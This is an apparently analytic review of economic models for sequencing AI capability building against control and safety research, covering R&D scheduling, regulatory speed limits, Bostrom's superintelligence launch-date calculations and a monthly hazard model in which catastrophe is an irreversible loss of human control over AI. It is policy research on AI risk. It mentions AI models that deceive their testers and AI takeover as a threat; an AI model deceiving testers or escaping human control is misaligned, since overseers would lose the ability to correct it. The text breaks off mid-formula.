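Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, found that a firm should spend more per year as its project approaches completion, because discounting gives it less reason to hurry at the start. Bad news lowers the project's value, so spending should then fall, sometimes to zero.

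One version of their model has several equally hard tasks in a fixed order. Suppose there are two tasks, a prize of 100 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, and a firm must pay 50q² a year to have a chance q per year of finishing its current task. The firm's best plan is to spend 42 percent less per year on the first task than on the second, so the first takes 3.7 years on average and the second 2.8. This difference comes entirely from discounting. A developer that puts control first would therefore work on it more slowly than one that leaves it until last, but the developer that leaves it until last is exposed for the whole 2.8 years.

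Grossman and Shapiro prove that, in this model, a firm should prefer a project of uncertain difficulty to one of known difficulty if both require the same progress on average. But more uncertainty isn't always better, because it can delay the discovery that a project is hopeless. Suppose success is worth 100. A program with a 25 percent chance of succeeding immediately, a 25 percent chance of succeeding after the firm has spent 20, and no chance after that is worth 35. A program with a 50 percent chance of succeeding after the firm has spent 10, and no chance after that, is worth 40, because the firm learns sooner when to quit. This is a reason to begin control research with the experiments that could show the project won't work.

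### When the assumptions fail

The sequencing rule assumes that the two tasks succeed or fail independently. With only two tasks, a correlation between the outcomes doesn't change the order, because the expected costs contain only each task's own probability of success, but it does affect whether the project is worth doing. With more tasks, it can also change the order. Ünlüyurt reports that the general problem with dependent tests is NP-complete, so no fast general method for solving it is known.

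The choice is harder when completing one task changes the other's chance of success. For example, if control research needs a built system to study, doing it first makes it less likely to succeed. The two orders then have different chances of reaching the payoff, so comparing their costs is not enough. *R&D pipeline management*, a study of research scheduling, includes such effects between tasks in its model.

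Control research also seldom ends in a clear pass or fail. Suppose that in the case with cheap control research, a quarter of the failures look like successes. The developer then builds 55 percent of the time instead of 40, and the cost of control-first rises from 50 to 65, still well below 108. But in either order, there is now a 12 percent chance that the developer ends up with an uncontrolled technology it believes to be safe. Ünlüyurt describes models that handle imperfect tests by penalizing wrong conclusions or limiting their probability. For a catastrophic loss, either would mean more testing before the developer accepts a pass.

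The rule also leaves out doing both tasks at once. Agnetis and colleagues prove that in their model the only reason to run tests simultaneously is to meet a deadline. Discounting gives another reason, since parallel work brings the payoff forward. Leus and De Reyck (2008), in *Ordonnancement de projets avec échec des activités*, examined a real drug project with a 16.2 percent chance of success and a discount rate of 1 percent a month. The project was worth about £10 million when the activities were done one at a time. It was worth £13 million under a schedule that ran activities in parallel and started each as late as the completion date allowed, and £16 million under the best schedule.

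When control research is cheap and its success is doubtful, only a large payoff justifies doing both tasks at once. Suppose each task takes one period and the discount factor is 0.9. Doing both at once costs 110 immediately, while doing control first costs 46 in present value. Getting the payoff one period earlier makes up the difference only if the payoff exceeds about 2,200. This calculation still favors parallel work too much, because parallel work would leave the developer with a working capability and a failed control program 48 percent of the time.

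The argument so far depends on the developer being willing to stop. There is some evidence that firms can abandon expensive projects. Pindyck lists American utilities that canceled nuclear plants in the early 1980s, including one that was more than 90 percent complete. He also cites a model by MacKie-Mason in which investors and managers have different information and conflicting interests, and abandon projects too often. But these firms stopped to save themselves money. A developer whose control research has failed may have to give up a capability from which it would still profit.

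If it would build anyway, control-first no longer saves money by stopping early, and in the case with cheap control research it costs 110, slightly more than the 108 of capability-first. Control-first still has an advantage if the exposure is counted as a loss of 100, because successful control research is finished before the danger exists. In those cases, capability-first adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.4 × 100 = 32. When the control research fails, the technology remains uncontrolled in either order.

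Other developers would keep trying to achieve control until they succeeded. Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, in *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, allow for something similar in manufacturing, where a factory can rework an item that fails inspection. If each attempt at control costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.4, regardless of earlier attempts, the developer spends 25 on control on average. Control-first then costs 125 and capability-first costs 120, because only a failure in capability building can now end the project. For such a developer, the argument from wasted spending favors building first. Exposure reverses this once its expected loss exceeds 6.25, equivalent to about a 0.6 percent chance of losing 1,000.

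## Theory: learning by waiting and learning by building

The control-first order assumes that researchers can learn to control a technology before anyone builds it. The main objection is that some dangers appear only once a system exists. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, turned this objection into a general dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then, companies have invested in the technology and users depend on it.

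Collingridge preferred technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be wrong. When nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he favored options with low fixed costs, because society loses less by abandoning them. A system of many small units is easier to change than a few very large ones, although it gives up economies of scale. In real options terms, he wanted developers to keep the option to stop even after building something.

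The dilemma is weaker for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine emits known chemicals, so regulators can predict much of the damage before the engine is on the road. Control has been harder when a technology does harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad, loosely defined set of capabilities. AI fits the last two descriptions fairly well. But some of what a developer learns by building doesn't require public use. For example, a developer can test how well a finished model breaks into computers without releasing it.

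### A speed limit on a grid

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. The model is set on a grid with time along the bottom and the level of a technology up the side. The level can stand for how capable the technology is or how widely people use it. In each period, a firm decides how far to move up, and it can never move down.

The firm doesn't know whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. It learns by waiting as it moves right on the grid, and by doing as it moves up. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other, because a side effect may become visible only after a technology has spent some time at a high level.

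Suppose a developer can choose nothing, a pilot or full scale in each of two years. The technology is safe with probability 0.8. If it is safe, the pilot yields 10 a year and full scale yields 100. If it is dangerous, the pilot loses 60 a year and full scale loses 300. A year of the pilot reveals an existing danger with probability 0.8, compared with 0.3 for a year of research without the pilot. The developer goes to full scale in the second year unless the first year revealed a danger.

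| First year | Value of first year | Value of second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Pilot | −4 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| Research only | 0 | 38 | 38 |

The pilot loses money on average in its first year, and a developer that finds a danger still has to bear it in the second. The pilot is still the best choice because the developer learns so much from it. Research alone should come first only if it could reveal a danger at least 57 percent of the time.

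Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that would choose differently from society because it bears less of the harm or collects more of the gain. In the example, a firm that bore a tenth of the losses would go straight to full scale, because it would value that at 148 and starting with the pilot at about 85. The firm may also know things the regulator doesn't, and the regulator may not know how the firm learns.

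The proposed remedy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's level in each period. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not go above it. The regulator sets the cap by working out what path it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and it revises the cap as that information changes. In the example, the cap would allow the pilot in the first year and full scale in the second unless a warning had appeared.

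Theorem 1 shows that no other system of taxes or limits guarantees society a better result than the cap, whatever the firm learns and however much it discounts harm to others. The proof has two parts. First, if the firm knows only what the regulator knows, no rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by steering the technology itself. Second, society doesn't lose when a firm chooses to go slower than the cap. For example, based on the pilot's returns alone, a firm that bears a tenth of the losses would give up the pilot only if it thought the chance of danger was above 62.5 percent, but society already loses at 15 percent. Any evidence that persuades such a firm to hold back would therefore also persuade the regulator.

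Theorem 2 concerns regulators who can't bind themselves to a plan. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. Time-consistency matters because a firm that expects the regulator to give way later might change its behavior now to bring that about.

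Both theorems concern the form of a good rule. They don't give a number for the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. Because the cap provides a worst-case guarantee, it holds back even a firm that has private evidence of its technology's safety until the regulator learns the same thing.

### When time also allows repairs

In an extension of the model, people can reduce the danger over time as well as discover it. A harmful technology can become beneficial, for instance because safety research succeeds or institutions adapt, and this is never more likely at a higher level of technology than at a lower one. A speed limit is still the best rule, but the regulator now has a second reason to set it low.

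Suppose in the example that a year of research has a 50% chance of repairing a dangerous technology if nobody has built it, but only a 25% chance once the pilot exists. Research alone in the first year is then worth 69 and the pilot about 65, so research should come first even though it reveals fewer dangers. If the chance of repair were 50% either way, the pilot would be worth 75 and again be the better choice.

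The case for doing control research first therefore depends heavily on the assumption that repairs get harder as a technology advances. But stronger AI systems may also make safety research more productive, and which effect matters more may well depend on the repair. Protecting a model's weights from theft is probably easier before the model is worth stealing, while researchers may need an advanced model to learn how such a model deceives its testers.

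### The risk in having seen no disaster

In a 2023 open letter, prominent public figures called for a pause in large AI experiments. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the letter seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's own earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), is a reason to be careful with that argument. It studies a firm that learns only by developing its technology further. They found that the worst kind of learning for society produces "weak optimism". As long as no disaster happens, the firm becomes just confident enough to continue, though the regulator would stop at the same level of confidence. They consider this natural when harms are rare and extreme, as with an engineered pandemic. Under a tax that rises steadily with development, society's losses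 in this case have no limit. Their solution is to charge a fixed fee, let the firm experiment freely up to a hard quota, and adjust that quota only when the regulator's beliefs change.

A few years without a disaster are good evidence against dangers that would have appeared by now, but weak evidence about dangers that only a more capable system could cause.

### The same question with one kind of learning

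Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns only by waiting. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does damage in every sector that uses it, and some of these sectors can't switch back.

Let μ be society's estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. As long as nothing happens, the estimate falls according to

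dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

A sector should adopt once its yearly gain exceeds μ × λ × η × K, where η is the chance that the sector can't switch back and K is the present value of what it would then lose. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is one half. μ is still above 8 percent after twenty years and about 3 percent after forty. The best policy is to begin with the sectors where damage would be smallest and speed up adoption later.

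Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years at 3.8 percent. The faster technology should take longer because the damage grows with its capabilities. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively few of them. This result holds only when the damage in a sector would exceed its output. The paper's formula also implies that the first sector should adopt the faster technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, so the slowdown comes later in the rollout.

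These long delays depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. If it took two years, society would learn as much in two years of waiting as it does here in 20. The more important assumption is that society learns at the same rate whether nobody uses the technology or everybody does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, but they also say that society may learn from early adoption, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

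In this model, the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone adopts it. The model therefore supports delaying the use of a capability while its developers keep building it, but not delaying the building itself. It also does not cover capabilities that are dangerous before anyone adopts them.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Gans instead assumes that people learn about a technology's harms only if it is used. In his two-period model, if a technology is harmful, the probability of discovering this equals the share of the economy that adopts it in the first period. He contrasts this with "lab learning", which is learning by waiting in the sense of Acemoglu and Lensman.

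Suppose full adoption yields 1 per period, a harmful technology does damage of 4, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let laboratory research detect half of all harmful technologies. Gans's payoffs then imply the following best levels of first-period adoption. (The table comes from the payoffs directly, because some formulas in the manuscript contain slips in the algebra.)

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Laboratory learning, irreversible |
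|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a 20 percent chance of harm, a society that can learn in the laboratory should wait, while one that can learn only from use should adopt the technology in about two thirds of the economy. At 28 percent, the technology does more harm than good on average, but a society that can learn only from use should still try it. If society can withdraw the technology afterwards, it should adopt it everywhere at once, even at a 35 percent chance of harm.

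Gans expects laboratory learning to work where a process is the same in the laboratory as in the world, as with drugs and building materials. He trusts it less where AI interacts with human behavior. Researchers can measure how a chatbot affects one student's homework in a laboratory, but they can't easily learn there how schools and students will adjust once everyone has one.

His advice to adopt everywhere depends on learning being proportional to use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that the first users provide the most information. In their model, the chance that a trial produces information is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of users in the trial, κ is the number that makes information certain, and α is less than 1. If α is one half, a trial with a quarter of κ users has a 50 percent chance of producing information, and a trial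 with a hundredth of κ has a 10 percent chance. A small trial is therefore the best choice when a technology looks too risky to release but the developer can withdraw it.

They treat an irreversible release as a single decision with no useful test beforehand, in which the regulator should allow the release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and forbid it otherwise. This fits the publication of a model's weights, which is all or nothing, but not a technology that a society adopts gradually. Gans finds that partial adoption of such a technology can be worthwhile even if nobody can reverse it.

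Guerreiro and colleagues also allow for developers who are more optimistic than society about harms. A developer that expects no damage isn't deterred by having to pay for it, so liability fails, and the regulator does better to require a trial and then decide on wider release. The first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), found that requiring testing or approval was not enough and recommended combining testing with liability. Both versions make the same case for a trial, but the best policy to accompany it evidently depends on the details of the model.

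### Why early safety work can miss its target

In all these models, learning happens at a given rate. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked what kind of work people should do at each stage. He argued that we are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends ten years on making one kind of AI safe may find that another kind was more dangerous, that others would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make the work easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

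Other work is more valuable when done early. Ord listed work that corrects the direction of the whole effort, training that makes people more capable, and anything that increases the resources available later, such as bringing more researchers into the field. He thought this work could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early. He was less certain about research that must proceed in a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. Such research has to start early because adding people doesn't shorten it much, but his examples from business suggested a lead of only a couple of years.

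When Ord wrote, a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, and a group of leading researchers put it at 2050. That left 25 to 35 years in which specific research could go wrong. In 2026 researchers can experiment on capable systems directly, so the penalty for working too early is smaller, though some remains because the most dangerous systems may still differ from present ones. Amodei's claim that early models taught safety researchers little fits Ord's argument and also suggests that a later pause is worth more. In a more recent essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can yet say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work for a wide range of dates.

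Ord allowed an exception for early technical research that shows whether a risk is credible or which part of it matters most. He counted such research as course setting. It is also the most valuable kind in a real options analysis, because its results can still change the decision to build.

### Which research to do before and after

Applied to the two orders, the models divide control research as follows:

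| Source | Before the next step in capability or use | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Research on possible misuse, before high-damage sectors adopt | Continued monitoring while low-damage sectors adopt |
| Gans, reversible use | Ways to withdraw the technology | Study of its harms in use |
| Gans, irreversible use | Laboratory tests, where they work | Study of harms that only partial adoption reveals |
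| Guerreiro and colleagues | Design of a small trial and the means to end it | Analysis of the trial, before wide release |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Whatever researchers can find or repair at the present level | Study of the new level, before the cap rises again |
| Ord | Choice of problems, training, long chains of research | Specific technical work on the systems that arrive |

Research that makes a technology reversible comes first even in the models that favor learning from use. In Gans's example with a 20 percent chance of harm and learning only from use, the technology is worth 0.92 if society can withdraw it and 0.43 if it can't. Research that made withdrawal possible would be worth doing even if it delayed everything by a full period, because the delayed value, 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83, is still higher than 0.43. Researchers can do this work without knowing what the harm will be, so it largely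 avoids Collingridge's dilemma.

For AI this would include securing a model's weights, keeping access to the model in the developer's hands, and making sure customers can manage without it if the developer has to shut it down. Security for the weights has to be in place before training ends, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

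## Calculated launch dates for advanced AI

The theory so far gives conditions under which waiting is better than acting, but seldom a date. A few researchers have tried to calculate a launch date for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. In the simplest calculations, the launch is a single irreversible step that either goes well or kills everyone. Safety research makes the launch less dangerous each year, but people face other dangers while they wait, and a safe superintelligence might remove some of them.

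### Binder's condition

The simplest of these models is Binder's (2021). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes it as a tradeoff between a background risk that accumulates and a one-off risk at launch. In the model, the only goal is for humanity to survive and end up with a safe superintelligence.

Let m be the background hazard rate, the yearly chance of extinction from causes such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Let a(t) be the probability that a launch at time t is safe. Humanity is still alive at time t with probability e^(−mt), so the overall chance of success is

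W(t) = e^(−mt) × a(t).

Let a(t) be the chance that a launch at time t is safe, and m the background hazard rate. The rate of change of e^(−mt) × a(t) is e^(−mt) × [a′(t) − m × a(t)], which is positive as long as a′(t)/a(t) is greater than m. Humanity should therefore wait while the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe launch is greater than the background hazard rate, and launch when the two are equal.

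Now suppose that safety work cuts the launch risk P = 1 − a at a constant proportional rate s. The chance of a safe launch then grows by sP a year. This gain shrinks even though s stays the same, because there is less risk left to remove. Setting sP/(1 − P) equal to m gives the risk at which to launch:

P* = m/(m + s).

If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, the results are as follows:

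| Background hazard per year | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 2.5% | 19% | 5 months |

A tenfold change in the background hazard changes the acceptable launch risk almost tenfold. The hazard also differs between decision-makers, and Binder notes that most of them care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch 21 years earlier than is best for humanity, if humanity's yearly chance of destruction is 0.1 percent.

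Publishing a safety method can then backfire. If the method cuts the launch risk from 10 percent to 8 percent, this government launches at once, although humanity would be better off waiting until the risk is below 1 percent.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom uses a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standard also counts everyone who might live later. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work and says the person-affecting standard is not the one he would endorse all things considered.

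He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

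(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 97 percent. Almost all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. Bostrom later wrote that it could be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable", because this first model leaves out much that matters.

His second model lets the launch wait for safety work. Let m₀ be mortality before the launch, 1/40 a year, and m₁ mortality after a successful one, 1/1,400. The launch that maximizes expected years of life comes when the risk has fallen to

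P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

This is nearly Binder's condition, with each person's own chance of dying in place of the chance of human extinction. It explains most of the gap between the two standards. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, Bostrom's planner waits 8 months, while Binder's would wait 29 years at a background hazard of 0.1 percent. (Because the rule is a level of risk and not a number of years, a planner who repeats the calculation every year won't keep postponing the launch.)

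Bostrom's delays include these:

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 58 years |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

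The planner launches early when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. At 1 percent a year, waiting reduces risk so little that the planner accepts a launch risk of up to 69 percent, so a project that starts at 50 percent launches immediately. At 90 percent a year, the planner waits until the risk falls to about 1 percent, which happens within two years. Waits are longest at rates between these extremes. For a starting risk of 80 percent, the formula gives a maximum wait of about 20 years, when progress is around 2.5 percent a year.

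Bostrom assumed the rates in the left-hand column of this table, choosing them to cover a wide range rather than estimating them from the record of safety research. A developer can therefore use the table to decide how long to wait only if they know which rate applies. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is zero at a rate of 1 percent and more than nine years at a rate of 10 percent.

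### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

If people care less about years further in the future, most of the 1,400 years lose their value, while an early death is nearly as bad as before. Discounting therefore favors waiting. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, launching now is better than never launching only if the risk is below 44 percent, compared with 97 percent without discounting. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent, the delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years.

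Bostrom also considers a future in which life is better as well as longer. If a year after the launch is worth twice a year before it, still with 3 percent discounting, the 2.6-year delay disappears. A higher discount rate can now shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin sooner. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is no better after the launch. If life is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

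People may also value their next ten years more than ten years added to an already very long life. Bostrom uses a typical level of this risk aversion from health economics. Including it restores a delay of 1.1 years at a starting risk of 20 percent and raises the delay at 50 percent from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

### Reaching the capability quickly and then pausing

The calculations so far assume that safety work progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom's multiphase model separates the time before anyone can build AGI, a system roughly at human level or above, from a pause between building it and fully deploying it. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to speed up their work. In his scenarios, risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the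 following five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

The first 1.3 years of the pause cut the risk by almost half, whereas the same length of time before AGI, with progress of 10 percent a year, would cut it by 13 percent. When AGI is five years away at that rate of progress, the best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent and 3 years if it is 80 percent.

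If the planner can also speed up the arrival of AGI, the best plan for the 20 percent case skips the five years and then pauses for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It brings the launch forward by four years but raises the risk at launch from 8.2 percent to about 10.5 percent. For people who count only their own remaining years, the earlier launch is worth the extra risk.

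This plan is capability-first in building and control-first in deployment. It depends on the developer being able to hold a finished system safely during the pause. Bostrom does consider that near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous, through new bioweapons for instance, and calculates what happens if mortality doubles once AGI is available. The best pause then gets shorter. If AGI is available today with a starting risk of 20 percent, it falls from 1.3 years to about 7 months. But the same hazard would also be a reason to reach the capability later, and he doesn't calculate how much later. (A monthly model of AI development puts a hazard into the building period itself.)

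Competition also limits the pause. Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive forms of pause is for the leading developer to give up its lead. However, he puts current leads at a few months, which is enough for the 3.6-month pause but not the longer ones. He also warns that pausing too early may make people less willing to pause later, and that a national pause may move the work to less careful countries.

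In another version, the planner doesn't know the starting risk and learns about it from tests. A system with launch risk r fails each test with probability r, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. The best plan is now a policy that responds to the results, like that of the holder of a real option, rather than a single launch date. When AGI is five years away and safety progress is 10 percent a year before it arrives, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. If AGI is available today, with the same rates of safety progress after its arrival, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Testing makes the planner better off in both cases, because the planner can launch early if the results are good and hold off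 if they are bad.

### When future generations count

Readers criticized the person-affecting standard in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit objected that counting quality-adjusted life years ignores much of what living people want, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that the standard may be one part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that concern for children favors a later launch, while concern for aging parents favors an earlier one.

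Another reader, Habryka, compared the standard to the outlook of someone willing to kill others to stay alive. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in later millennia. He added that his earlier papers had used the impersonal standard, which is even further from how governments decide. Habryka answered that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

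Habryka's last point is the important one for the date, because even a modest concern for future people changes it a great deal. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to about 6. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, every case in Bostrom's basic table has a delay of at least 28 years. (The same commenter found a misprint in that table: for a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent, the delay should be about 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

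The discussion also raised objections that apply even if only living people count. A badly aligned AI, or one that obeys only a few powerful people, could make life worse than death for many. Long life might also go only to the rich. Bostrom's basic calculation leaves out both possibilities, and including them would favor a later launch.

Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, and that faster progress would be a reason to wait. He had calculated the best pause if, before deployment, ordinary mortality fell to 1/1,400 a year. With AGI available today and a starting risk of 80 percent, the best pause rises from 6.3 years to 18 at a discount rate of 3 percent, and is 34 years at 1.5 percent. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, so he leaves it out of his main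 tables.

### Acceptable risk and spending to reduce it

The economist Charles Jones reached similar conclusions about longevity without trying to set a launch date. In his 2024 article *The A.I. Dilemma*, he considers how long a society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends mainly on relative risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. At a relative risk aversion of 1, people would accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. At 2 or 3, they would accept 2 percent or less, because people who are already well off gain little from more goods.

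This changes if the AI also improves health. Even at a relative risk aversion of 3, people would accept a risk of about 25 percent from an AI that halved mortality. Jones and Bostrom both find large acceptable risks when AI prevents many ordinary deaths, because death from cancer and death from AI are equally bad to someone who cares only about the total chance of dying.

A society can also spend money to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of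 GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

His formal model supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. The Klement on Investing newsletter article on the results, *preventing the terminator scenario*, reports 5.9 percent of GDP when the spending can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent when people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

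These sums also depend on an assumption about how much protection the money buys. But the conclusion that society should spend something on safety depends less on such assumptions than a launch date does, because it holds across most of Jones's cases. It also requires no delay, since a developer could pay for much more control research while it builds. Jones's figures alone don't show that it should stop building.

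### Whether standing still is safe

Binder treats the background hazard as constant, but new technology may change it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if any dangerous technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimizes the total risk of catastrophe is typically positive and may easily be high. They consider the long-term survival of civilization, so their case for speed does not depend on ignoring future generations.

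An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), explains the reasoning. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), where

X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Faster progress means less time at each level, so it lowers X. Suppose that the world has to cross a dangerous stretch of technology, with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, and that the crossing takes 100 years at the present speed. It survives with probability 61 percent. At twice the speed it needs only 50 years, and the probability rises to 78 percent. If it stops halfway for good, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

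They call this danger state risk, because it comes from remaining in a dangerous state. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as launching a superintelligence. Faster development doesn't change the total transition risk if each new technology carries a fixed risk, but it raises the total if faster experimentation makes each experiment riskier. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business readers, quotes the 2025 version's conclusion that growth in the second case can be too fast for safety, but that the safest rate is above zero whenever some state risk exists.

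The safest speed is positive, but it can still be slower than the present one. Let g be the speed of progress, where the present speed is 1, and let state risk in the example contribute 0.5/g to X. If transition risk adds 0.1g, the safest speed is about 2.2 times the present one. If it adds 1g, the world should slow down to about 0.7 times the present speed. The result therefore rules out stopping forever, but a temporary delay for control research can still reduce total risk.

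Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect growth to make societies safer because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. In their model the hazard first rises with technology and then falls as this spending grows. Carl Shulman, quoted in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner treats safety policy as one collective decision for the whole world. Rival companies and governments don't decide collectively, so societies may grow richer without spending more on safety.

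The 2024 model's case for acceleration without a policy response assumes that every technology affecting the hazard speeds up together. The paper gives a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule and the hazard equals A/(1 + t)². The chance of survival is about 14 percent if A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, and zero if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5. An AI developer that speeds up capability building while control research continues at its old pace is closer to this counterexample than to the balanced acceleration in the main result.

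## A monthly model of AI safety research and development

Bostrom's launch dates depend mainly on how fast safety research reduces the danger, and he had to assume that rate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows the rate. He models an AI lab month by month. Catastrophe can happen while the lab is still building, so he can compare a year of safety research at the start of development with a year of it later.

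The model covers a takeoff period that begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

### Compute, knowledge and two kinds of hazard

The lab divides its computing power, or compute, among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent, and the total doubles every six months. The speed of capability research grows with the square root of the compute it gets. Stronger models speed it up further, and by the end it is ten times as fast for the same compute. Progress is therefore slow for a year and then very fast, and the upper half of the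 capability range takes only the last three months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger of every later model by e^(−S). At the usual 5 percent share, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra compute has diminishing returns. If s is the safety share, the lab learns at

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

times the usual speed. The first 0.5 is what it learns without any dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. If it puts all its compute into safety research, twenty times the usual amount, it learns only 2.7 times as fast.

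The monthly hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S),

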